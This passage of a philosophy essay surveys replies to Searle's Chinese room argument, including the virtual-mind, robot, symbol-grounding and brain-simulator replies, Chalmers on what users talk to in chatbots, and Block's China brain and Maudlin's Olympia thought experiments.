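Suppose the operator is a tall Californian who had eggs for breakfast, and he hands out a strip that means "I am short and I had rice porridge". He hasn't lied, because he doesn't know he has told anyone anything. This makes the second step very plausible. Cole allowed one exception, the operator's industriousness, since a lazy operator would presumably produce worse answers.

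The third step is more doubtful. Nobody in the room ate rice porridge, and a virtual mind that came into existence when the program started has never eaten anything, so it must either have a false memory or be playing a part. Either way, we can't simply infer its traits from its answers. Cole can do without most of this step, because if the operator's beliefs and memories have no influence on the answers, any mind that gives them is probably not the operator's.

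None of the steps requires such a mind to exist. When an answering machine plays the message "I'm in Paris until Tuesday", the machine doesn't believe that it is in Paris, and it contains no second mind that does. The belief belonged to the person who recorded the message. In his comment on Searle, Schank similarly credited the understanding to whoever wrote the rules. This comparison doesn't refute Cole's fifth step, which concerns only what the operator's ignorance fails to show.

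### One program, two people

Cole's second argument was meant to establish that a virtual mind would also be distinct from the whole system:

1. A single program could answer questions in both Chinese and Korean.
2. The two sets of answers could display quite different knowledge, memories and desires, and each answerer could deny knowing the other's language.
3. If there is a mind behind each set of answers, it has the traits that those answers display. One mind therefore knows Korean and the other doesn't.
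4. Nothing can both know Korean and not know it, so there are two minds.
5. One system runs both, and it can't be identical with two different minds. So neither mind is identical with the system, or with the operator.

The third step assumes that the denials are true. A spy who speaks Korean may convincingly deny it, so a defender of the systems reply could say that the system knows both languages and hides each from speakers of the other. The fourth step also has a gap, because perhaps a system can know Korean in one part and not in another, just as a house can be warm in the kitchen and cold in the cellar without contradiction.

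Strictly, the fifth step's conclusion is also too strong, because the system could still be identical with *one* of the two minds. But it runs both in the same way, so picking the Chinese speaker over the Korean one would be arbitrary. Rapaport (1990) was generally sympathetic to Cole's arguments in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, his comments on them at a philosophy meeting in New Orleans.

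The fictional characters Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson would pass the same test. Holmes plays the violin and Watson was wounded in Afghanistan. They have incompatible traits, so they are different people in the stories, and neither is identical with Arthur Conan Doyle or with the book. It doesn't follow that Holmes has a mind. Cole's argument shows how many minds there would be if there were any. His comparison with video games has the same limitation, since few players believe that the characters understand what they say.

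Something can also be virtual, real and distinct from the machine that runs it without having a mind. A bank's computer may hold one account that is overdrawn and another that is in credit. Neither account is identical with the computer. Unlike Holmes, both accounts exist, and the difference between them has effects, because the bank will refuse a payment from the first and allow it from the second.

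Sloman and Croucher's condition would help tell these cases apart. It requires a system to have stored beliefs and motives that direct its attention and choices, and that develop through a long series of experiences. Holmes's love of music directs nothing, because Conan Doyle decides what he does next. A bank balance affects what happens, but it isn't part of anything that has motives or learns. A program could meet the condition, and meeting it would be a better reason to believe in a virtual mind than the fact that the answers aren't the operator's. Searle would reply that he could carry out that program by hand too.

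### The virtual symposium

*Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992) is an email debate about virtual minds among four researchers, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. They disagreed on most points, including whether the operator runs the program.

The computer scientist Donald Perlis extended Maudlin's point to the case where the operator memorises the rule book. On his account, the operator's brain produces the operator's mind, which produces a second mind, Virtual Jah-Sur, by doing the low-level work that neurons would otherwise do. The operator might painstakingly move his mouth to make noises that seem odd to him, while Jah-Sur would know that they were Mandarin words and be unaware of the effort.

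Perlis imagined someone who follows rules about dots on a screen and small motors without knowing that the result is brilliant chess, an example much like Turing's paper machine. Perlis thought nobody would deny that there was a game of chess. Harnad did deny it, arguing that chess needs a player and that in a chess program "there is nobody home!" He thought the moves could merely be interpreted as chess.

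Harnad named the mistake he saw here in the title of *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors* (Harnad, 1990). He described people who project a meaning onto something, such as tea leaves or a dream, and answer every doubt by reading more meaning off it. A program that can pass for a pen pal makes this mistake especially tempting, because it will always support the interpretation. He warned that anyone who drops the distinction between understanding and being interpretable as understanding must also drop the distinction between real and simulated fires.

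To stop us from reading our own meanings into a program's symbols, Harnad recommended translating them into a code we can't read, and restoring their meaning only so far as the system connects them to real objects. But a friend's letter would also become unreadable in such a code, and that would be no evidence that the friend meant nothing by it. The comparison with fire is also inconclusive, because simulating some things produces real instances of them. Chalmers pointed this out about causal loops, and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes asked Harnad whether it was a fantasy that his Macintosh was running Word.

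Harnad's better argument was that Searle had found a way to check from the inside whether a computer that answered well also understood, which nobody could do before. By becoming the computer, Searle had gained a "periscope" into it, and he reported no understanding. Perlis objected that Searle had looked at the wrong level. The theory under attack predicts that the operator would not share the mental life he produced, so he would report no understanding even if the theory were true. Perlis was right that the report therefore doesn't refute the theory. But it is no evidence for a second mind either, since Searle would report the same thing without one. Perlis said repeatedly that he was attacking a supposed disproof of computationalism, not trying to prove it.

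### Does the operator run the program?

Hayes rejected Searle's argument for another reason. He thought that the operator only simulates a computer running the program, as a programmer does when checking code with pencil and paper. A computer's circuits make it carry out each instruction, whereas the operator chooses to do so and can stop at any time. If the program isn't running, the operator's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about programs that are.

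Hayes proposed a test in which someone asks the operator in English, "How's it going?" while he is working on a Chinese question. If the operator snaps that he is trying to keep track of all these rules, then according to Hayes the program was never running. Hayes could imagine someone learning the rules so thoroughly that the program did run, but he expected that person to fall into a kind of coma while a second personality took over. He wondered what would happen if someone then asked, in Chinese, what was in the left trouser pocket.

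Ned Block thought that a person can become a mechanism that follows a set of rules by deciding to obey them. An operator who says "Shut up" is still an implementation, though a faulty one. Perlis added that we can interrupt an ordinary program with a keystroke and resume it later without concluding that it was never running. Harnad asked whether it could matter if a finger or a mechanical device moved the bead on a one-bead abacus.

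Hayes insisted that a conscious person following the rules isn't running the program. Computationalists want to explain minds by mechanical steps, so an account in which a conscious person performs the steps assumes what it was supposed to explain. Although it is reasonable to require a theory of the mind to avoid this assumption, it is strange to make that a condition on running a program. An operator who is careful enough passes Chalmers's test for an implementation, since he would also have followed the rules correctly if the questions had been different. Hayes admitted that his own notion of implementation was not yet exact. His view is also awkward for anyone who believes the program creates a second mind in the room, because it can't create one there if it isn't running.

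### An objection from India and an experiment

In 2002, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued against the reply with a version of the room as large as India, in which Indians do the processing. He found it very implausible that carrying out an algorithm could produce "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that made no difference to the consciousness of the people doing the work. But a virtual mind wouldn't be disembodied, since it would stop when the people stopped. It is also unclear why understanding spread over so many people should affect what any one of them is aware of. Penrose had a separate reason for doubting that computation could produce consciousness, based on Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems, but the room adds little to it.

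According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Kaernbach tested the virtual-mind reply empirically in 2005, with negative results. His participants learned the rules of a finite field, a small, closed system of arithmetic. On a clock with five hours numbered 0 to 4, for instance, 3 plus 4 makes 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters, so on this clock a participant might learn that D and E give C. Participants first used a table of the rules and eventually knew them by heart.

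The participants who hadn't heard what the letters stood for learned the rules but reported no knowledge of the letters' meaning. Kaernbach then looked for hidden knowledge by comparing their reaction times with those of a control group who knew. If the two groups were quick and slow on the same problems, the uninformed group might have been doing arithmetic without realising it. The patterns were quite similar, but Kaernbach could explain the similarity by the load on memory and by the way one response prepares people for the next. Neither depends on what the letters mean, so he found no evidence of tacit understanding.

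This is some evidence against Damper's suggestion, made about his multiplication tables, that people come to understand rules just by using them. It is much weaker evidence against virtual minds. According to the reply, the understanding belongs to a mind other than the participant's, so there is no reason to expect it to show up as the participant's own tacit knowledge. Also, no defender of the reply thinks a small table of sums is the right program for a mind.

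### What people talk to when they use a chatbot

Cole had to imagine a program that answers as two different people. Large language models, neural networks trained to predict text, now converse with many people at once, so what each person is talking to has become a practical question. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities, each tied to one conversation's thread of memory, rather than to the abstract model or the particular hardware running it.

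Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that she is allergic to peanuts, and Ben asks the same chatbot for a satay recipe. If the service keeps their conversations apart, the record of the allergy affects the chatbot's later answers to Ana but not its answers to Ben. The same model produces the answers to both, and the same computer may be processing them. If Ana and Ben are each talking to something, and only one of those things has a record of the allergy, then they are talking to two different things, and neither the model nor the computer can be both.

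This is Cole's second argument with a real case instead of the Chinese and Korean speakers. The real case is better because it doesn't depend on believing anyone's denials. An engineer could delete the record of the allergy and see whether the answers changed.

Chalmers draws a parallel with *Severance*, a television series about office workers who undergo an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home, so that the person at the office knows nothing about the person at home. The comparison helps with counting minds, because each worker has one brain but two streams of memory. But viewers already know that both halves of a worker are conscious, because they share a living human brain, and nobody knows whether either of the two conversations involves consciousness.

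Chalmers claims only that the things we talk to are "at least quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires", and treats whether they have genuine minds as a further question. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objected that this largely avoids the interesting problem, because it concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, or what, if anything, the conversation is like for the other party. Phenomenology is indeed missing, but we need to know which thing we are asking about before we can ask what it experiences. The bank accounts also have separate records that affect what happens next, so having such records is not enough to show that something has a mind.

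The character that a model plays is another candidate for the virtual mind. One conversation can include several characters, since a user can ask for Julius Caesar, then Genghis Khan, then the usual helpful assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions chatbots such as ChatGPT alongside video-game characters as familiar models of virtual agents. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, instead treats our exchanges with chatbots as make-believe, in which case the assistant has no more of a mind than Sherlock Holmes. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that the better these systems mimic human language, the more easily we see them as more human-like than they are, especially when we use words such as "knows" and "believes".

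The online essay *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* defends the possibility that language models are conscious, but its candidate for consciousness is whatever produces the text, not the characters in it. When a model writes a story about Caesar and Khan, nobody thinks that Caesar and Khan are conscious. This view is further from Cole's position and closer to the systems reply. Someone who thinks that the assistant is a virtual mind has to explain why Caesar isn't one. The same model produces both, and in both cases what the character has already said affects what it says next. The assistant may last longer or have more memories, but a user could keep talking to Caesar for just as long.

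## The robot reply

The operator could write 汉堡 all day without ever seeing a hamburger, and supporters of the robot reply think this is why he doesn't understand the word. They agree with Searle that a computer shut away with its symbols can't know what they mean, but they don't think this limit applies to all computers. Suppose we put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and its program makes the robot walk about, hammer nails and eat. The robot's symbols would then be linked to hamburgers as well as to other symbols, and these links might give them a meaning.

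The reply starts from how people learn words like "hamburger". Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, cooked or eaten one, or have heard about them from people who have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boden, Dennett, Harnad, Rey and the philosopher Jerry Fodor all endorsed some version of the reply at some point. To assess the reply, we need to know what kind of link to the world could produce meaning.

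### Causes and histories

On the simplest theory, a symbol means whatever usually causes it. Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, developed a theory of this kind for symbols in the head. Putnam examined it in his Gifford Lectures, explaining its basic claim that cats cause "cat" tokenings (occurrences of the symbol). Not every cat has to cause one. It is enough that cats often do, or do so more often than any other single kind of object. So if a certain state of the robot usually occurs because there is a hamburger in front of the camera, that state is about hamburgers.

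The philosopher Fred Dretske began instead with the mathematical theory of information. In his early work, a signal carries the information that a dog is present only if, given the signal, the probability that a dog is present is 1. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age in roughly this way, even if nobody counts them. That independence from people matters in a dispute with Searle, who held that a computer's symbols have only the meanings people give them.

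Causal theories have trouble explaining mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a symbol that both dogs and blows to the head can cause. Intuitively, the symbol means "dog", and the blow produces an error. But if a symbol means whatever causes it, this one should mean "dog or blow to the head", and it would never be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. He later proposed that the symbol means "dog" because blows wouldn't cause it if dogs didn't, whereas dogs would still cause it if blows didn't.

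Ruth Millikan, and Dretske in his later work, appealed to history instead. A frog snaps at any small dark speck that moves past it, including a pellet thrown by an experimenter. On Millikan's account, the state that triggers the snap represents food, because it helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the speck was food, so the pellet causes a mistake. Dretske gave learning a similar role within a single life. If a robot keeps using a state to guide its grip because the state has indicated cups in the past, indicating cups has become the state's function. Surprisingly, such theories imply that an exact copy of the robot, formed by chance this morning, would have no states about cups.

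Putnam's best-known example, from 1981, is a brain in a vat, cut off from the world and wired to a computer that feeds it a virtual one. The brain might think in something that sounds just like English, but Putnam argued that its word "vat" would not refer to vats, because it has never had any contact with them. It could not wonder whether it was a brain in a vat. This conclusion is awkward for Searle, since the brain presumably has all the causal powers of a normal brain. Searle rejected Putnam's conclusion and continued to think of meaning as subjective and tied to consciousness. But the example shows at most that links to the world are necessary for meaning, while the robot reply also requires that adding them to a computer be sufficient.

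### More symbols for the operator

Searle's first answer was that the reply "tacitly concedes" that there is more to cognition than handling formal symbols, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. He is right about the strictest form of strong AI. Two computers could run the same program, one in a robot in a real restaurant and the other connected to a simulated restaurant. On a causal theory, their symbols would mean different things, so the program alone doesn't determine what they mean.

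The concession is smaller than it looks, though. Elsewhere in the article, Searle described strong AI as the claim that a formal program "with the right input and output" is sufficient for intentionality. A supporter of strong AI could argue that the right input is input that comes from real hamburgers. And someone who gives up strong AI altogether can still believe that a computer in a robot would understand Chinese, which is the question most people care about.

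Searle's other answer was to put the operator inside the robot. Some of the symbols the operator receives come from the robot's camera, and some of the symbols he hands out move its arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, the camera's signals reach him as binary digits on a ticker tape.

We can extend the toy rule book to the robot. Suppose the tape reads 0110 whenever the camera points at a hamburger. A new rule tells the operator to copy out 汉堡 if he finds 0110 on the tape and 你看见什么 on the strip, and another tells him to punch 1001 into a second tape. Outside, someone has asked the robot what it sees, and it answers "hamburger" and reaches for the hamburger. The operator has only matched more shapes. Searle concluded that the operator understands nothing new and that the robot has no intentional states either, since it moves only because of its wiring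 and its program.

The example is convincing evidence that the operator wouldn't learn what 汉堡 means, but no causal theory implies that he would. According to such a theory, the symbol is about hamburgers because hamburgers cause it, whether or not he knows that they do. His ignorance therefore doesn't test the theory, just as it didn't test the claim that the whole room understands. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) repeats Searle's point that cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese", but treats the argument as setting the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator doesn't.

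Rey combined the robot reply with the systems reply in 1986, and the combination is stronger than either reply alone. The encyclopedia supports it with two examples. If we asked the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might answer "My old friend Shakey", but if we telephoned the operator, he would complain about the same four walls. And if the robot smashed up much of Tokyo, we wouldn't charge the operator with murder, because he wouldn't have known what he was doing. Like Cole's questions about height and breakfast, both examples suggest that the words and actions aren't the operator's, but they don't suggest that the robot means anything by them.

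### Fodor and the man in the robot's head

Fodor's 1980 comment on Searle, *Searle on what only brains can do*, granted that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought Searle was wrong about robots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fodor argued that a computer with the right causal connections to the world could have beliefs about it, and that a connection running through a man in the robot's head is not the right kind. He thought Searle had shown at most that this one odd connection is inadequate, and had wrongly inferred that every other connection would be too. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind of connection was.

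Searle replied to Fodor in the same issue that the argument applies to any causal link between a symbol and what it stands for. No matter how egg foo yung causes the Chinese symbol for egg foo yung, the operator can't tell what the symbol means unless he is aware of the connection. If he is aware of it, his awareness already has intentionality, so symbols and causes alone are no longer producing the meaning. Searle said the right link was any link that produced intentional content in the agent, such as a visual experience or a belief.

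Searle's reply assumes that a symbol gets its meaning when somebody interprets it, which causal theorists deny. A toddler who understands "dog" knows nothing about the path from her retina to the brain state that stands for dogs, and nobody inside her head has to discover that path before she can think about dogs.

Fodor's position had a different weakness. If all that matters is whether hamburgers reliably cause the symbol, a careful operator should do as well as a wire. Fodor needed to explain why a person in the causal chain breaks the connection, and "we don't know yet" doesn't explain it. He might have done better to say that the robot could understand Chinese even with the man in the chain.

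By 1991 he had changed his mind. *Yin and Yang in the chinese room* argues that the operator isn't running the program at all. In a machine that really runs a program, each symbol must be the proximate cause of its effect, with no one in between who reads it and decides what to do. So the room does not run what a Chinese speaker's brain runs, and the operator's ignorance is not evidence about the brain or about a machine that does run it.

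Searle called Fodor's objection "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had received. As he saw it, Fodor was claiming, without argument, that the man fails to carry out the program's steps precisely because he sets out to carry them out.

Fodor's new view is close to Hayes's claim that the operator only simulates a computer. An electronic computer also has many small physical events between a stored instruction and its result, so Fodor has to explain why those steps can involve transistors but not a conscientious clerk.

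### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system instead of "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He illustrated the problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Suppose you know no Chinese and look up 大, which is defined as 不小. You then look up 小 and find 不大. Both definitions are correct, because 大 means "big", 小 means "small" and 不 means "not", but you could go back and forth between the two entries for ever without learning what either word means.

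Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a *second* language from such a dictionary would be very difficult, but people who decipher ancient scripts can do something similar because they already have a language and know what people tend to write about. Learning it as a *first* language looked impossible to him, and he thought this was closer to the position of a computer that has only symbols.

The philosopher Tim Crane objected to Searle's argument by suggesting that if the operator memorised the rules and then "started acting in the world of Chinese people", he would soon realise what the symbols meant. This is surely true. If a waiter brought him a hamburger each time he wrote 汉堡, he would learn what it meant within a few meals. But he would be relying on his own eyes and on a concept of hamburgers that he already had in English. Searle could agree with Crane here, because the example shows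 a man learning a language, not a program producing understanding. Crane accepted that if meaning depends on the outside world in this way, thinking can't be just symbol manipulation.

People don't need to learn every word through contact with the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network in which words lead to the words they help define. Because the network contains circles, no one can learn the whole dictionary from definitions alone, but someone who already knows a suitable set of words can learn all the others from their definitions. In the toy example, a person who has learned 不 and 大 in some other way can work out 小. The practical question is how many words need grounding from outside the dictionary, and which ones.

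### Harnad's solution and what it leaves out

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad, unlike Searle, presented his problem as one researchers could hope to solve. He thought the usual answer, connecting the symbols to the world "in the right way", made the problem sound much too easy. Many researchers imagined a self-contained symbol system to which engineers would later attach a camera. Harnad thought that picking out the things symbols refer to was nearly the whole problem of cognition.

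Harnad proposed grounding words in the senses. When a horse comes into view, the system forms an analog copy of the shape that the horse casts on its retina or camera. By comparing such copies, it can judge how alike two animals look. It can't yet tell which of them are horses, because the shapes of horses and mules blend into one another. The system therefore has to learn which features reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them, and Harnad suggested using a neural network for this. The word "horse" then names the category that these features pick out. Once the system has grounded "horse" and "stripes", it can learn "zebra" from a definition, without having seen a zebra.

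Harnad thought that such a robot would escape the Chinese room argument. Turning light into a signal is a physical process, not a computation, so the operator can't do it by following rules. Memorising the rule book therefore no longer makes him the whole system, so we can't tell from his ignorance whether the system understands.

Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, answered Harnad, "Maybe so, but who cares?" He saw no reason to think that sensors, computation and a neural network would together have the causal powers of a brain. He also objected to the word "grounding", arguing that it is unnecessary if it means that a symbol has content and irrelevant if it means something else. This is too quick, because a theory of grounding is supposed to explain *how* a symbol gets its content, which is a separate question from whether it has any. But Searle was right that Harnad had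 not shown that a grounded symbol must have content of its own.

Harnad agreed that he hadn't. In his published answer, he wrote that only minds have meaningful states, and that the meaning comes entirely from what it is like to be in them, as there is something it is like to think that the cat is on the mat. He wondered whether grounding gives a robot meaning in this sense, or only makes its behaviour fit our interpretation of it more closely. By 2012, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he had concluded that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

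If he is right, better sensors won't settle whether a robot understands, and the robot reply is incomplete without a theory of consciousness. Fodor and Millikan would reject this, since neither explained content in terms of experience. Others have looked for the basis of feeling in the body. Tom Ziemke argued in 2016 that a robot with layers of bodily regulation, somewhat like an animal's control of its temperature and energy, might have a basis for emotion as well as meaning.

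### A robot that tidies kitchens

Engineers now build robots of roughly the kind that Searle's critics imagined. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The company trained it on pictures and text from the web and on recordings of robots at work, many of them controlled by people. When told to clean a kitchen, the model generates a short written next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes how the robot's arms should move over the next second or so. The company tested it in homes that were not in its training data, where it could tidy kitchens and bedrooms but still made mistakes.

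Such systems are now a standard topic in teaching. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) covers them and uses the term "large language model" broadly, to include models that process images and commands as well as text.

π0.5 is some help to the robot reply. It is not a finished language program with a camera attached, which was the design Harnad criticised, because the same network handles the images and the words. When it writes "pick up the plate", a plate in front of the camera is normally part of the cause, and the words affect where the gripper goes. It also gives the historical theories something to work with. If the robot picks up a bowl instead, we can call this a mistake by comparing it with the recordings that shaped the network, and not just with what an onlooker happens to want.

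Searle would reply that people made those recordings and wrote the captions, so any meaning in the system is borrowed from them. But children also learn most of their words from people who already know them, and nobody concludes that a child's words have only borrowed meaning. Anyone who uses this reply therefore has to identify another difference between the child and the robot, which for Searle is the child's brain.

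π0.5 changes nothing on the main point. In 1980 Searle granted his critics any behaviour they liked, including hammering and eating, so a robot that can clear a table is no evidence against him. The network receives the camera's images as numbers and sends numbers to the motors. With enough time, an operator could do all the arithmetic in between without learning that there was a kitchen. Harnad's answer is also still available, because the operator would not be doing the work of the camera or the arms. We cannot tell from the robot's success whether it feels anything as it picks up a plate.

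Most of the words in π0.5's training data have no such link to its camera or its arms. It can find a plate, but it can't see or handle a mortgage or a Tuesday. If its symbols for these are grounded at all, it must be through their relations to words like "plate", much as a reader of the Chinese dictionary could work out 小 from 大.

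## The brain simulator reply, with water pipes and the Chinese nation

SAM answered questions about restaurants from a stored script. Supporters of the brain simulator reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley and MIT, propose a program that contains no information about restaurants. Instead, it reproduces each nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. The supporters argue that if we deny that a machine running this program understands the story, we must also deny that the speaker does, because the program and the brain go through the same steps at the synapses, where one nerve cell acts on another.

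For example, the rule book might describe a simplified cell that fires when its incoming signals add up to at least 3. Two of its connections have a strength of 2, and a third, which inhibits it, has a strength of −3. If only the first two are active, the total is 4 and the cell fires. If all three are active, the total is 1 and it does not fire. The operator can do this arithmetic without knowing that it involves a brain, let alone Chinese.

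Searle thought it odd for supporters of strong AI to make this reply, since they had hoped to do without neuroscience. That is a fair comment on their research plans, but it doesn't count against their thesis, because a program that copies neurons is still a program. If running it were enough for understanding, the thesis would be true.

### Water pipes

Searle answered by imagining an operator who works a large system of water pipes with valves. When Chinese symbols arrive, the operator looks up in his English instructions which valves to open and close. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, and when he has turned the right taps, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the operator nor the pipes understand Chinese, and absurd that the two together might. Against that last idea, he added that the operator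 could in principle learn the layout of the pipes and do all the neuron firings in his imagination.

Searle argued that the program is "simulating the wrong things about the brain." It copies the formal pattern of which cells fire and in what order, but leaves out the causal properties that enable a brain to produce understanding. He thought the pipes proved that a system can have the formal pattern without those causal properties.

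The water pipes prove this only if they don't understand, and Searle's reason for thinking they don't has changed. In the original room, the operator did all the computer's work and could tell us that he didn't understand the Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that here he only helps the system run, so we rely on the intuition that waterworks don't understand anything. Leibniz relied on a similar intuition about his mill. But a visitor walking through an enlarged brain would also see only parts acting on one another, so the intuition would count against brains too.

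If the operator imagines the pipes, his own report becomes relevant again. But this is the same move as having him memorise the rule book, and Copeland's objection still applies: a part of a person may be able to do something that the person can't. Running the pipes in his head is also much harder to imagine than memorising the rule book. Churchland and Churchland give a figure of about 10<sup>14</sup> connections for a human brain. At one connection a second, the operator would need about three million years to go through them once. It is hard to be confident about what someone who could do this would understand.

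Searle also considered a "combination reply", in which a robot has a computer in its skull that simulates every synapse of a human brain, and it behaves just like a person. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit this robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it. But he thought the robot's behaviour would persuade us, and the simulated synapses would add nothing. If we then found out that an operator inside was following rules about meaningless symbols, he said, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Someone who accepts the brain simulator reply has no reason to stop crediting the robot with a mind, since they think the rules describe how a mind works.

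### A stadium, an office and a nation

Other writers had already imagined computers made of people. In Dneprov's Soviet short story *The Game* (1961), 1,400 young mathematicians sit in rows in a stadium. For about four hours they receive binary numbers from their neighbours, do small sums and pass on the results. The next day their professor asks whether anyone speaks Portuguese. Nobody does, but together they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian.

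The mathematicians had acted as parts of a Ural, a Soviet computer, so Dneprov's story is closer to the original room than to the brain simulator. Zarubin concludes that machines can't think. A student called Golovin objects that nobody attributes thoughts to a single neuron, because many neurons produce a thought together. This is essentially the systems reply, 19 years before Searle's article. Zarubin answers that the air must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the participants knew about. This ridicules Golovin's idea but doesn't refute it. A supporter of strong AI could also agree that nothing in the stadium understood Portuguese, because a simple translation program is hardly the right program for a mind.

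The next case, about pain, came from a talk that Lawrence Davis gave at MIT in 1974, which Dennett (1978) reported in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*. Davis imagined a giant robot with offices and telephone lines in place of a nervous system. If the clerks in these offices do whatever a functionalist theory says pain requires, the theory implies that the robot is in real pain, even if the clerks are comfortable. Functionalists have to either accept this consequence or change their theory.

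In 1978 Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, described a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. Each man carries out one line of a machine table, which lists the system's output and next state for every combination of current state and input. One man's job might be to watch for light 17 while the card on the wall shows state G, then press button 191 and change the card to M. Block then replaced the little men with the billion people of China, each with a two-way radio, and the card with letters displayed on satellites. For an hour, the nation would control the body as your brain would.

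Many later versions give each citizen the job of a neuron instead. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, each citizen whose phone rings then calls the people on their list, and the pattern of calls matches the pattern of firings in a brain. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* also discusses a neuron-level version. It concedes that the citizens would get bored and careless, but finds the case perfectly intelligible.

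The version based on a machine table needs far more people than the version with one person per neuron. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), the Churchlands objected to Block that representing a mind adequately would take at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> people. A machine table gets so long because it has separate lines for each overall state of the system, and just a hundred million cells, each either on or off, have about 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> possible combinations.

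Block's argument was about conscious experience, such as the way a toothache feels. If that feeling is a certain state in the machine table, the nation must have the feeling whenever it is in that state. Block thought there was at least "prima facie doubt" that the nation would feel anything, and therefore doubt about the theory.

Block admitted that intuitions of this kind are fallible, so he looked for a reason behind his own. He first considered whether the system seemed mindless simply because it contained people. He imagined matter whose particles are really tiny spaceships, flown by intelligent crews so as to behave just like electrons and protons. If you lived on food grown from this matter, your body would gradually come to be made of it, but Block thought you would still think and feel. He suggested that the nation seems mindless partly because it doesn't share our neurophysiology,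 and perhaps not our psychology either. This is a weaker reason to doubt a system that copies every firing in a brain, because such a system would process information as the brain does. Block's own argument therefore gives Searle less help against the brain simulator than you would think from the later versions.

Searle asked about understanding, which may or may not require experience. Someone could accept that Block's nation understands questions and still doubt that it feels anything. The participants' knowledge also matters less in Block's case. If the nation copied a Chinese speaker's brain, nearly all the citizens would understand Chinese, but that wouldn't show that the nation did. By the same reasoning, their ignorance of a language wouldn't be evidence that the nation didn't understand it.

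### Maudlin's water troughs

The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Maudlin's computer alongside Searle's water pipes. But Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, refused to rely on the intuition that water can't have a mind. He found it incomprehensible that pulses of water might produce a toothache, but just as incomprehensible that electrochemical impulses in neurons do. He called it a "ploy" to build a computer from absurd materials and then ask whether they could be conscious.

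His own argument is about parts of a machine that do nothing:

1. A machine called Klara runs a program that is supposed to produce a toothache. Her memory is a row of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0.
2. We record which troughs Klara visits, fills and empties on one particular run, and rearrange them in that order.
3. We build a simple arm that moves along the row and fills and empties the same troughs. It would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't running Klara's program.
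4. We add a float to each trough and connect each float to a jammed copy of Klara. If a trough's contents differ from the record, the float moves and releases the copy, which takes over. Maudlin called the whole machine Olympia. She would now respond correctly to any contents, so she is running the program.
5. If the contents match the record, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays still. Only the arm does anything, exactly as it did in step 3.

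Suppose someone adds a second block to each copy of Klara, so that the copy would jam again if a float released it. Nothing touches these blocks on the recorded run. But Olympia would no longer respond correctly to different contents, so she is no longer running the program. If the program produces the toothache, the blocks must have stopped the toothache without affecting anything that happens. Maudlin found this incredible and concluded that no computational theory of consciousness can be right.

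Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replied that Maudlin had misunderstood the difference between an algorithm and the computation a machine carries out, and that a computational theory was still possible. Maudlin thought his argument was less obviously a threat to theories of understanding, because understanding depends more on what a system would do in other circumstances. But he still found it strange that putting the blocks in would stop Olympia from meaning what it says, when it would produce the same words in the same way.

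Maudlin agreed with Searle that running a program is not enough for a mind, but he left open whether a hydraulic brain could be conscious if pulses of water acted on one another as nerve impulses do. Searle's pipes don't quite fit that description, because an operator following instructions determines which valves open.

### The Chinese gym

By 1990, researchers were building artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. In the example Churchland and Churchland described, signals pass from a layer of input units through a hidden layer to a layer of output units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and each unit adds up the signals it receives, much like the toy cell above. Researchers can train the network without having to write rules for the task. They give it example inputs with the correct outputs and adjust the weights until it produces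 those outputs.

Churchland and Churchland argued that such a network turns one pattern of activity into another without following rules for manipulating symbols. Searle's argument was about machines that do follow such rules, so they thought it wouldn't apply to networks even if it were sound. They also thought their luminous room gave reason to doubt that it was sound.

Searle had two answers. First, he imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English and who do the work of the units and connections. In Copeland's more detailed version, the people pass one another green tokens for signals that excite a unit and red tokens for signals that inhibit it. Each person has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many, and changes it during training when the trainer shouts instructions. With the right lists, the gym gives correct answers to Chinese questions. Nobody in it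 understands Chinese, and Searle saw no way for the system as a whole to learn what the words mean.

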